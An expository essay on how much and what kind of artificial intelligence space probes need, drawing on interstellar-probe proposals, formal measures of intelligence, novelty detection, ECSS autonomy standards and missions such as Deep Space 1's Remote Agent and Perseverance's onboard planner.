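Writers on interstellar travel imagined broadly intelligent probes long before this debate. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, suggested that an advanced civilisation might send probes to about a thousand nearby stars. One might already be in the solar system, listening for radio signals and repeating them, so that people on Earth would hear echoes seconds or minutes later. People could repeat the signal again to show that they had noticed the probe. It would then test how well they could receive its signals and begin its message, perhaps with a television picture of a constellation.

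A simple program could do everything up to that point. Bracewell's probe needs breadth because it would also carry a large store of information and a computer that could "converse with us." People would teach it their language, perhaps with a pictorial dictionary, and could then ask about anything. It could not consult its makers, because sending a question to a civilisation 100 light-years away and getting an answer would take 200 years. Bracewell thought such details would "present no problems" once contact was made, but the probe would need nearly all of its intelligence to handle them. The first probe he suggested humans send was much simpler and would listen for artificial radio signals at two nearby stars and report back.

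Freitas designed a probe that would copy itself. On reaching another star, it would land a 443-tonne package of machinery on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, the package would build itself up into a 346,000-tonne factory, doubling in mass about every 52 years. The factory would then build a new starship over the next 500 years. Without the factory, the original machines would take 390,000 years to build the ship.

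Specialised robots do most of the work. Freitas lists 13 kinds, including Miners that dig ore, Chemists that refine it and Verifiers that inspect the products. The central computers need broader abilities because they must choose a suitable moon, coordinate production and repairs, and deal with emergencies and unexpected events for a thousand years. Freitas says the computers of the simpler Daedalus had to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition," and his own would be at least ten times as complicated. He suggested testing a complete probe in the solar system before launching one to the stars. This would expose many design faults, but not those triggered only by conditions outside the solar system.

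Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, argued that humans are alone because another civilisation's self-replicating probes would have reached us by now. He assumed that the probes would have "intelligence comparable to the human level" (quoted by Quotewise). They would also be universal constructors, which he defined as machines that can make any device from the right materials and a construction program (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*). A probe could follow such programs without general intelligence. It would need human-level intelligence only if it had to write programs for devices its makers had not foreseen.

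In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) denies that replication requires human-level intelligence. His probes would have to decide what an asteroid contains and whether they could move the material to a factory. He says this takes great skill, far beyond the AI of 2012, but "within fairly narrow parameters." He adds that limiting the probes' intelligence might be desirable even if engineers could build human-level machines. Ellery also wants the AI of a replicating probe to be capable enough for its job but constrained so that it cannot do harm.

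Barlow's machines can be less capable because people on Earth would keep directing them. The first probes would go to stars within about 20 light-years, so an exchange with Earth would take about 40 years at most, far less than the thousand years he allows for building a factory and sending out new probes. A probe that found complex life would report it and await instructions, perhaps after building its factory and exploring the system. Every hundred years the nearest colonies would ask Earth whether to continue, and they would stop the project after a thousand years without a positive reply. Earth could decide questions of strategy at this pace, but a probe could not wait decades for instructions on how to handle a factory fire. It would also have to recognise life without help before it could report it.

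Replication isn't needed for nearby targets. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found that self-replicating probes outperform single-use messengers like Bracewell's in searches of more than 1,000 stars and at distances beyond 100 light-years.

### Many cheap probes instead of one clever one

Ellery assumes a costly craft with many instruments, aimed at a chosen star. His 2023 talk mentions an alternative that he credits to Lubin, which is to send millions of tiny craft so cheaply that most of them can fail. He says this "makes sense for today." If each craft has a chance *p* of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

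1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each craft has a one in a thousand chance of success, sending 5,000 gives a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and none of them needs to repair itself. Weight also favours small craft. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) estimates that a payload with the computing power of a human brain would weigh hundreds of tonnes around 2050.

Sending many spacecraft works well against the simpler kind of unknown, where a familiar quantity has an unknown value. University of Illinois' *Concept for interstellar object encounters developed, then simulated using a spacecraft swarm* (2025) describes a plan to meet objects that enter the solar system from elsewhere. The underlying study looks for the positions from which several spacecraft would gather the most information. If nobody knows exactly where an object will pass, spreading the craft out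 improves the chance that one gets a good view. But identical craft share the same weaknesses, as Brooks and Flynn's rovers would, and taking more photographs of a strange frost cannot replace doing an experiment on it.

Engineers on Earth could still adapt a swarm between launches, using what earlier craft found. If the first wave photographed the frost at Alpha Centauri, they could add a conductivity sensor to later craft. Each such revision would take over half a century, because the journey takes at least 50 years and the pictures take more than four years to come back.

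## What counts as enough competence for a probe

How much intelligence a probe needs depends on its mission. A craft that photographs a planet as it flies past has very different tasks from one that builds a settlement there. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, by Andreas Hein of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter, therefore starts with possible missions and lists the tasks each would involve.

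### Four types of probe

Ellery's classes depend on whether the craft stops and whom it meets. Hein and Baxter instead sort probes by how much they must decide and do for themselves:

- An *Explorer* carries out a science programme that people planned before launch, in a star system whose main properties they already know. It can make spare parts from designs it carries. Daedalus is an example.
- A *Philosopher* plans its own research. It notices unexpected phenomena, forms hypotheses and tests them, while obeying rules such as those against contaminating other worlds.
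- A *Founder* uses local materials on a large scale, for example to build a habitat for humans. It might also raise the first settlers from frozen embryos or change the conditions on a whole planet.
- An *Ambassador* handles first contact with extraterrestrials on behalf of humanity and tries to avoid harm to either side.

They assign tasks to the four types as follows:

| Task | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
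|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise patterns in signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devise scientific hypotheses | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test hypotheses | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify resources | | | Yes | |
| Design things | | | Yes | |
| Process resources | | | Yes | |
| Construct things | | | Yes | |
| Check and test the results | | | Yes | |
| Translate unknown languages | | | | Yes |
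| Hold conversations | | | | Yes |

The table has no rows for self-repair or course correction, though an Explorer would have to do both during the flight. It also lists design only for the Founder, although a Philosopher can design its own equipment in the written description.

Hein and Baxter argue that most applications of these probes do not need AGI, because a mission consists of specific tasks and good enough specialised AI could in principle perform each one. They make an exception for tasks that themselves depend on general abilities, such as the Founder's. A space colony is so complex that things would go wrong in ways nobody predicted, and the probe would have to improvise. Altering a whole planet would leave even less room for mistakes. They expect a probe for such projects to need a broad range of abilities at or above the human level.

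Their answer depends on whether each row of the table is a specific task. Recognising images is one, because engineers can state what the software should find and check whether it finds it. Devising hypotheses is different, because a good hypothesis could be about anything the probe meets. Hein and Baxter suggest that an early version could make new hypotheses by recombining and altering known ones from a library. If the library held the ideas that frost creeps into joints and that salty ice conducts electricity, a program might suggest that frost in a joint is conducting electricity, without any wider intelligence. But it would also produce a lot of nonsense, since a library of 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 pairs. Choosing the few pairs worth testing requires knowledge of how the world works, so general ability may be needed for that step.

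Their power estimates are also hard to reconcile with their answer. They allow dozens to hundreds of megawatts for the computer of a Philosopher, Founder or Ambassador, because they assume that an AI at or above human level would use as much energy as a simulation of a human brain. They allow less power only for the Explorer.

### Three measures of intelligence

A formal measure of intelligence might seem able to settle how much a probe needs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and it earns a numerical reward for doing well. Its universal intelligence is

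Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

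Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure. It plays superbly, but chess is a single environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a much cruder program would score higher. This program keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. The ranking is reasonable for a measure of generality, but the cruder program would be unsafe in charge of a lander, where a random action might open a fuel valve. The measure gives no extra weight to the place where the probe is going. It is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can compute *K* in every case.

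Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, replaces these fixed weights with ones that suit the environments and goals of interest. He calls the result *pragmatic general intelligence*:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(*g*, μ) × τ(*g*, μ, |*T*|) × *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*)

- π is the agent, such as the software that runs a probe.
- μ is an environment, and ν(μ) is the probability of meeting it.
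- *g* is a goal, and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of that goal in that environment.
- *T* is a stretch of time and |*T*| is its length. τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that length of time, and 0 if it does not.
- *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing the goal in that environment for that time.
- Σ adds the results for every combination of environment, goal and time.

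Suppose that a Europa lander has an 80 per cent chance of coming down on hard ice and a 20 per cent chance of coming down in slush. Photographs carry 75 per cent of the weight and drilling carries 25 per cent, and planners judge both after one month. The lander always gets its photographs, but drilling earns 0.8 on hard ice and nothing in slush. Its score is

0.8 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) = 0.91

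This suits a probe much better, because planners can use their own estimates of where the probe is going and what they want from it. Despite the measure's name, an agent can score highly without being general. Hein and Baxter, who use the measure to compare their probes, note that an agent expecting 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one expecting 0.4 on a single goal.

Goertzel therefore measures breadth separately. He converts how well an agent does in each context into a probability distribution and calculates its entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. An agent that does equally well in four equally likely contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, and one that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0. The calculation uses only the proportions, so an agent that does equally badly in all four also gets 2 bits.

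He also has an efficient version of the main measure, which divides expected reward by the computing resources the agent uses. A lander that earns 0.95 with ten units of computing would score 0.095, and one that earns 0.5 with one unit would score 0.5. If the spacecraft could power either computer, planners would probably still choose the first lander.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The core of his formula, for each task, is

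generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution that designers built in. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system received in training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that neither the original system nor the simplest solution to the training examples supplies. Each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The full formula also weights each task by its value and the skill it requires, includes the chance that training succeeds, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

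Two hypothetical landers walk equally well on ice. Engineers built 90 per cent of the solution into the first, which got 5 per cent from training and worked out the last 5 per cent itself. Its score is the share it worked out divided by the share it was given, which is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The second began with 30 per cent, got 20 per cent from training and worked out the other half, so it scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. By this measure the second lander is about 19 times as intelligent, but a mission engineer would usually prefer the first because less of its behaviour is left to chance.

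Chollet might not object, since he says that performance is the right measure when people only want the specified task done, but not when a system must handle situations its creators did not plan for. His formula therefore applies more to the frost in the cable joint than to ordinary walking. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that intelligence is only the ability to acquire skills efficiently, but accepts that this ability is one sign of it.

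Chollet's distinctions may be more useful to a mission planner than his formula. He separates an intelligent system, which learns, from the *skill program* it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. If engineers finished a specialised AI on Earth before launch, it would be a skill program.

He also ranks systems by how far from familiar conditions they can work. *Local generalisation* handles new cases of a known kind, such as an unusually steep slope. *Broad generalisation* handles situations the creators could not foresee, but within one wide field such as driving or housework. *Extreme generalisation* handles entirely new tasks in many fields, as human intelligence does. A lander that had to cope with strange frost would need broad generalisation within the field of running a lander, but not extreme generalisation, so designers have options between a fixed list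 of responses and a human-like mind.

### An Explorer outside the solar system

Hein and Baxter use Goertzel's measure, without the τ term, to argue that an Explorer has a basic limitation. They compare the environments it might encounter with those in the solar system, using a similarity function that equals 1 when the two sets match and falls as they diverge. They conclude that the Explorer's pragmatic general intelligence approaches 0 as similarity approaches 0.

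The conclusion follows only because they have already assumed it. Their premise is that the Explorer earns a reward close to 0 in any environment sufficiently unlike the solar system. If *q* is the probability that the probe is in such an environment, then

score = (1 − *q*) × reward inside + *q* × reward outside

The score approaches the outside reward as *q* approaches 1, so it falls to 0 when that reward is 0 and would approach 0.4 if the reward were 0.4. The equation cannot show how well an Explorer would do at another star, because somebody must first estimate the outside reward.

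Hein and Baxter set it near zero because they imagine software that consists of a neural network trained in advance and a planner with fixed objectives, neither of which adapts well to unfamiliar surroundings. This is a serious worry if the probe must recognise alien life, but less so for navigation, since a Kalman filter relies on laws of motion that hold everywhere. Similarity matters only in the features that a task depends on. Software that measures slopes could work as well on a planet with a purple sky and unknown minerals as it does on Mars.

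Leaving out τ also hides the value of waiting. A lander that stops in front of something strange earns no reward that day, and neither does one that drives into it and breaks, but over a year the one that stopped may recover and finish its work. If planners judge the whole mission, safe mode can raise the reward outside the design conditions well above zero, provided help arrives.

Adding abilities does not guarantee a better score either. Hein and Baxter describe an Explorer that uses an onboard workshop to make its telescope larger. The change shifts the craft's centre of mass, so the craft burns more fuel and has a shorter working life.

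### A machine that proves its own improvements

For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter suggest a *Gödel machine*, a design they credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of the machine deals with the environment, and the other searches for a mathematical proof that a change to the machine's code would increase the reward it can expect over its lifetime. When that part finds a proof, the machine makes the change. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Hein and Baxter conclude that its pragmatic general intelligence would at least equal an Explorer's.

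A Gödel machine may usually perform only as well as the software it starts with. If it starts with an Explorer's software and never finds a proof that a rewrite would improve it, it remains an Explorer. It may even do slightly worse, because the search for a proof uses power that an ordinary Explorer could spend on its work.

Useful proofs could be extremely hard to find. A twelve-letter word takes up roughly 100 bits, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need about 40,000 years to go through them all. A proof about spacecraft software would be far longer than 100 bits. A sensible search would skip most candidates, but it still might not find a useful proof before the frost reached the battery.

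Hein and Baxter also mention AIXI, a theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. No computer can run it, and Goertzel calls a computable approximation "completely unrealistic to compute."

A proof also needs premises, which the machine can take only from its observations and the description of the world its designers gave it. If that description cannot represent a frost that conducts electricity, no proof will account for one. If the description is wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

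In their discussion of the Ambassador, Hein and Baxter also use Löb's theorem to argue that the probe could not prove a more powerful alien program safe. Roughly, the theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true," it can already prove X. A system that could prove in general that its own proofs were reliable could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. They note that the theorem also causes trouble for an AI that reasons about a more powerful version of itself, which a Gödel machine would have to do. Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem.

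### When breadth is worth its cost

With realistic estimates in place of zero, the same kind of calculation can help planners choose between probes. Suppose that a specialist, a probe with specialised AI, scores 0.95 inside its design conditions and 0.10 outside them. A generalist, which has broader abilities, scores 0.80 inside the same conditions and 0.60 outside. These figures are invented. If *q* is the chance of being outside, the expected scores are

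specialist: 0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.10 × *q* = 0.95 − 0.85*q*

generalist: 0.80 × (1 − *q*) + 0.60 × *q* = 0.80 − 0.20*q*

The specialist and the generalist break even when *q*, the chance that the probe meets conditions outside the design conditions, is 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. The generalist is better when *q* is higher than that. In general, if the specialist leads by *a* inside the design conditions and the generalist leads by *b* outside them, the break-even chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

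If people on Earth could often rescue the specialist, raising its outside score to 0.50, the generalist's lead outside would shrink from 0.50 to 0.10 and the break-even chance would rise to 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. With a 40 per cent chance of leaving its design conditions, the specialist would then be the better choice at Europa but the worse one at Alpha Centauri, even with the same software. This comparison slightly favours the specialist, because people could help the generalist too. If they raised its outside score to 0.70, the break-even chance would be about 0.43.

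The more activities a probe carries out, the more likely it is to meet conditions it was not designed for. If each of 20 independent activities has a 2 per cent chance of taking it outside its design conditions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Specialised AI is therefore safer for an Explorer with a short, fixed plan than for a Philosopher that keeps inventing new experiments.

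The better of the two probes may still not be good enough. If a space agency requires an expected score of at least 0.90, the generalist can never qualify. The specialist qualifies if *q* is below about 6 per cent, or about 11 per cent with help from Earth. Above those figures the agency should launch neither.

The number *q* is the hardest to estimate, because engineers cannot count the things they have not thought of. They can limit the damage from a bad estimate if the probe can detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for.

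### Detecting a surprise and responding to it

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on this ability through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme counts a situation as novel when it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes plans to measure how well agents detect, characterise and accommodate novelty.

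The Europa lander would detect the frost by noticing that the current through the cable joint differed from what its software predicted. It would characterise the frost by working out that something between the contacts conducts electricity and spreads in the cold. It would accommodate the frost, or adapt to it, by heating the joint or sending power by another route.

Detection requires the least intelligence because it only labels something as unknown, as Chien's black list does. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) contrasts this with open-world learning, which adds the new category to those the software can already recognise. Even detection can be difficult, though. *NovelCraft* (2022), a test built on a version of the video game Minecraft, adds objects such as explosives, fences or jukeboxes to a familiar world. Only a few images from each altered game show the new object,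 so the software has to pick them out from many ordinary ones.

Alarms are also unreliable when surprises are rare. Suppose a rover takes 1,000 photographs a day, one of which shows something new. Its detector catches 90 per cent of new things but flags 1 per cent of ordinary photographs. That gives about ten false alarms a day and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. A rover that stopped for every alarm would get little done.

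*AI Autonomy* (2022) distinguishes *absolute novelty*, something an agent has never seen, from *contextual novelty*, something unexpected in its setting. Familiar things can therefore still surprise a probe. A rover may know what dust and solar panels are, yet have no explanation for dust that collects on the underside of a panel. *AI Autonomy* also points out that novelty depends on what the agent knows. A frost that is new to the lander may be familiar to a chemist on Earth, which is one reason asking for help works.

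Researchers on SAIL-ON also sort novelty by what has changed. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. A strange rock on Europa would be a new object, and a frost that disables cables would involve a new interaction. The researchers also grade each novelty as easy, medium or hard to accommodate. A probe might therefore detect a novelty immediately but not know how to deal with it.

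Adapting also carries risks. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022), which is mainly about chatbots, puts detection first, before characterisation, adaptation and risk assessment. A lander would need to assess risk because heating the joint might melt the frost and spread it further. The same work discusses catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old knowledge when it learns something new. A lander would be worse off than before if it learned to handle frost but forgot how to point its antenna.

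Detection is enough if the probe can stop safely and people can take over. When it cannot wait for them, a rough characterisation may be enough. The lander doesn't need to know the chemistry of the frost if a short heater test shows that the current leaks less when the joint is warm. A probe needs something like Chollet's broad generalisation only when it must invent a response.

### Levels of autonomy in European spacecraft

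European engineers already specify how much a spacecraft must do without people. ECSS (2025), the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, sets out four levels of autonomy for normal operations in its standard *Space segment operability*:

| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission |
|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers direct it, mainly in real time, and it has limited means of handling safety problems alone |
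| E2 | It follows a schedule that controllers planned and sent in advance |
| E3 | It responds to events with procedures stored on board |
| E4 | It works towards goals and revises its own plans to reach them |

These levels measure autonomy, not breadth. A scheduling program that rearranges 50 familiar activities to meet its goals could reach E4 and still be specialised AI of the kind Chien works on.

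The standard deals with faults separately. A spacecraft must detect a failure, isolate it so that the damage does not spread, and in some cases recover by itself. It may begin by repeating a command or switching to a spare unit. If one level of the system cannot handle the failure, the next level takes over, up to the control team on Earth. People must also direct the recovery from safe mode. If something prevents the craft from reaching safe mode, such as a solar flare that disrupts the sensor it uses to find its position among the stars, it enters a simpler survival mode, from which it can keep trying to reach safe mode.

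The standard also requires engineers to avoid false alarms, and it forbids fault-detection software from acting on a single reading. If the rover with the unreliable detector needed two independent readings, its false alarms would fall from ten a day to one every ten days, and it would still catch 81 per cent of new things. The real gain would be smaller, because two photographs taken moments apart in the same confusing light are not independent.

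ECSS assumes the wait for help will be fairly short. For deep-space missions, it recommends that a craft be able to survive in safe mode for ten days plus the longest period in which the Sun interferes with contact. If that period were two weeks, the craft would have to last 24 days to meet the recommendation. A signal takes more than 120 times as long to reach Alpha Centauri and return.

The ECSS standard covers any "nominal or predefined contingency situation," so a craft that complies with it may still be unprepared for a kind of event that nobody listed. However, engineers must design safe mode to work from any starting condition.

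ECSS also favours predictable software. After a spacecraft responds to a fault, it must end in a configuration that engineers can determine in advance, and controllers must be able to switch off each autonomous function. A Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own code, would have great difficulty meeting the first requirement. Missions may adapt the standard to their needs, and an interstellar mission would have to, because a command to switch off a function would take more than four years to arrive.

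### A test of sufficiency

Planners can decide whether a probe is competent enough by asking five questions about its mission:

1. What tasks must it perform, including repairs and responses to faults?
2. How long can a problem with each task last before it causes harm, including the loss of scientific results?
3. How soon can help arrive, counting both the signal's journey and the time people need to find an answer?
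4. How reliably must the probe perform each task?
5. Can engineers show before launch that it is reliable enough?

A probe is competent enough if, for every task, it can either solve any problem that arises or stay safe until help arrives, and if engineers have good evidence that it will do so as reliably as the mission requires.

Suppose frost would disable the Europa lander in ten hours. Past recoveries from safe mode took about 56 hours on average, so the lander would probably have to act before people could help. It might only need to switch off the affected circuit, which specialised software can do. If the frost took a month to cause harm, the lander could report it and wait. It would need broader abilities only if the frost would cause harm before people could help and no prepared response would prevent it.

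The reliability required of each task rises quickly with the number of tasks. For a mission to have a 90 per cent chance of completing all 20 of its tasks, each task must succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time, if failures are independent. To be 95 per cent confident of that figure, engineers would need about 600 trials of each task without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the real conditions, which is feasible for a drill in known kinds of ice but much harder for an open-ended investigation.

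Hein and Baxter propose tests for every task in their table. Engineers could check image recognition with simulated pictures. They could test translation by having one AI invent languages for another to decipher. A Philosopher would have to do extensive research within the solar system, and its trials would be most realistic in the outer solar system, where signal delays make human help slow. Good discoveries on a hundred moons would give engineers some reason to trust it, though all of those moons would be in our own solar system.

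An Explorer at another star could pass the test with specialised AI if astronomers knew its destination well and it could maintain itself. A Philosopher would find the second and third questions harder, because waiting for advice after each experiment would take too long. A Founder would have difficulty because a mistake in a habitat could kill people long before Earth replied. The fifth question would be hardest for an Ambassador, because engineers have no extraterrestrials to test it on.

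When a probe fails the test, planners can change the mission instead of adding intelligence. They might drop a task, keep the craft in orbit instead of landing it, or give it more time before harm occurs. If the frost threatened the Europa lander by draining its battery within ten hours, engineers could fit a battery that lasts about two days longer, which they already know how to test. The lander could then last through an average recovery.

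## How specialised systems have coped on real missions

Several missions have used specialised AI to control a spacecraft or part of its work. The software has mostly performed its intended tasks well, even in places no machine had visited before. When something happened that its designers had not allowed for, people on Earth usually found a solution if the craft could wait for one.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

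In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology, to a program called Remote Agent. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes this as the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft.

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of commands, each with its own time. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as working out the craft's orbit for an hour every day and running the engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the three programs that turned goals into action:

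- The planner filled in the steps that each goal required. To work out its orbit the craft had to photograph asteroids, and to photograph an asteroid it had to face it, so the planner added a turn.
- The executive broke each step into commands and checked the results. If a device had to stay on for an hour and went off, the executive turned it on again.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed, and then looked for a repair.

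Livingstone ruled out every combination of faults that contradicted the readings. Suppose the executive switches on a heater but the current sensor reads zero. The switch may be working or stuck, and the sensor may be working or broken, which gives four combinations. The zero reading rules out the one in which both work. If the heater then gets warm, that rules out the two in which the switch is stuck, so the sensor must be broken. Engineers don't have to write a rule for each combination in advance. This helps with the problem Jones and colleagues described, that a list of single failures misses the ways they combine.

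The reasoning programs use a general method but rely on specialised knowledge. Bernard and colleagues say the programs could fly unchanged on other missions, though each mission would need a new model of its own spacecraft.

During the flight, engineers simulated four failures that looked real to the software. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), Remote Agent made a new plan when the camera seemed to be stuck on, and restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding. It also recognised that a sensor had failed, rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one would not fire. The team had chosen these faults beforehand, so the simulations tested whether the software worked as intended more than whether it could handle unexpected failures.

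### A deadlock in flight

On the second morning, Remote Agent unexpectedly failed to turn off the engine. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traced the problem to a deadlock between two parts of the executive that ran at the same time. Each was waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. This could happen only if the two parts reached a certain point in the wrong order, and the code lacked a safeguard to prevent it.

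The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If flight conditions had matched those on the ground, that many clean runs would have given 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a deadlock was below about one in a thousand per run. The team may have been unlucky, or slightly different timing on the spacecraft may have made the bug more likely. Two years earlier, researchers had found the same kind of error in Remote Agent by using a tool that searches through the possible orders of events in a simplified version of a program.

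JPL credits Remote Agent with listing possible reasons for the failure, but people did most of the troubleshooting. They sent simple commands to get more information, stopped the experiment and identified the cause by late afternoon. Livingstone's model described the spacecraft, but the fault was in Remote Agent's own code.

The team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. Instead, they approved a new six-hour experiment with the uncorrected software, since the bug was unlikely to recur in so short a time. The team designed and tested the experiment overnight. When it ran that Friday, some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup, but its record of the spacecraft's condition was now wrong, though the error did no harm.

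Nayak and colleagues report that the two runs met 100 per cent of the experiment's objectives. The objectives were abilities the team wanted to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure, so meeting them all doesn't mean the software made no mistakes.

The team had also planned the flight around a weakness in the planner. The tests assumed that the spacecraft needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. This was one of several reasons the planner sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. It was too late to rework all the tests, so the team designed a schedule that avoided the most difficult combinations. The planner would then fail at only about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, and the team prepared a procedure for those cases.

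### Choosing rocks on Mars

AEGIS, a program on the Curiosity rover, makes the much smaller decision of which rocks to target with ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a tiny spot and measures the light this produces to determine the rock's composition. Without AEGIS, the rover must wait after each drive for scientists to look at pictures of its new surroundings before it can aim the laser.

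AEGIS finds the outlines of rocks in pictures from the navigation cameras, measures properties such as the rocks' size and brightness, and ranks the rocks by how well they match what scientists have asked for. It then points ChemCam at the best match. It can also correct the aim when people have chosen the target. At a distance of three metres, an aiming error of three milliradians moves the spot by nine millimetres, enough to miss a thin mineral vein.

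Over 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without intelligent targeting. These figures come from a *Science Robotics* summary reprinted in Yirka (2017), *JPL scientists predict future space probes will have artificial intelligence to operate autonomously*.

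This is good evidence that specialised software can work in a place nobody has seen before. Each rock was new, but the scientists could describe the kind they wanted in terms the program could measure. The 93 per cent refers only to rocks of that kind, so AEGIS could score just as well while passing over a rock that a geologist would have found fascinating for a reason nobody had specified. A poor choice also wastes only one measurement and does not endanger the rover.

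### The On Board Planner

Before the Perseverance rover launched, Chien called it "quite stupid" and wanted it to move on to its next task when it finished one early. It now does so using a program called the On Board Planner, which it has worked under since 5 October 2023 (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

Before that, controllers fixed the time of every activity in advance. They could not predict exactly how long a drive would last or how cold the rover's joints would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. Parjan and Gaines say in *In OBP We Trust* (2024) that every Mars rover mission had faced this problem. If controllers allowed two hours for a drive that took 80 minutes, the rover might sit idle for the remaining 40. This wastes energy because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, as Chien notes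 in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025).

The planner makes a schedule as follows:

1. It takes the activities in an order of priority that people have set.
2. It gives each one a time when the rover will have enough energy and no conflicting work.
3. It adds the necessary heating beforehand and decides when the rover should sleep. Heating takes longer on a cold morning, and two activities that use the same parts can share it.
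4. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends noticeably early or late.

Perseverance's onboard planner never moves an activity to make room for a later one on the list. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call this scheduling without backtracking. It can make the rover miss tasks it had time for. Suppose the rover is free from noon until two. Its most important task takes an hour and can be done at any time, while another task must start at noon. If the planner schedules the most important task at noon, it will drop the other one, although both would have fitted if the most important task had gone second.

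In return, the planner always finishes, which Chien's team proved by showing that each part of it has only a limited amount of work to do. Remote Agent's older planner did backtrack, and sometimes searched until its time ran out. The trade was probably a good one for a rover that cannot wait for the perfect schedule.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days and carried out 11,864 activities. It had also made 10,688 schedules, or about 16 a day. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that the planner had passed 700 days by December and that problems with it have never forced controllers to return to fixed schedules.

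How much extra science this produced is less certain. Controllers can add optional activities, which the rover performs only if it has energy to spare. Over more than 300 Martian days it completed 96 per cent of them, adding about 7.7 per cent to its other activities. Chien calls this analysis informal. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 per cent. The two figures may be compatible, because a rover that saves energy also spends fewer days recharging, and the count of optional activities excludes that benefit.

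The planner was also in control when Perseverance drilled a rock called Cheyava Falls in 2024. The sample contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. But the planner only scheduled the rover's work, while scientists chose the rock and recognised why it mattered.

Development of the planner began in 2016 and formal testing in October 2021, about eight months after controllers started operating the rover on Mars. Before putting the planner into regular use, engineers built tests from plans the rover had already carried out, tried the software briefly on Mars three times, and trained more than 150 staff. The designers had a great deal of experience with the unknowns the planner had to handle, such as how long a drive would take.

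### Driving over unfamiliar ground

Perseverance also steers itself with a program called AutoNav, which photographs the ground ahead, maps hazards in three dimensions and plots a path around them. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity used an early version for about 5 per cent of their driving, and Perseverance has used AutoNav for about 90 per cent, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026). By 11 October 2026 the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world.

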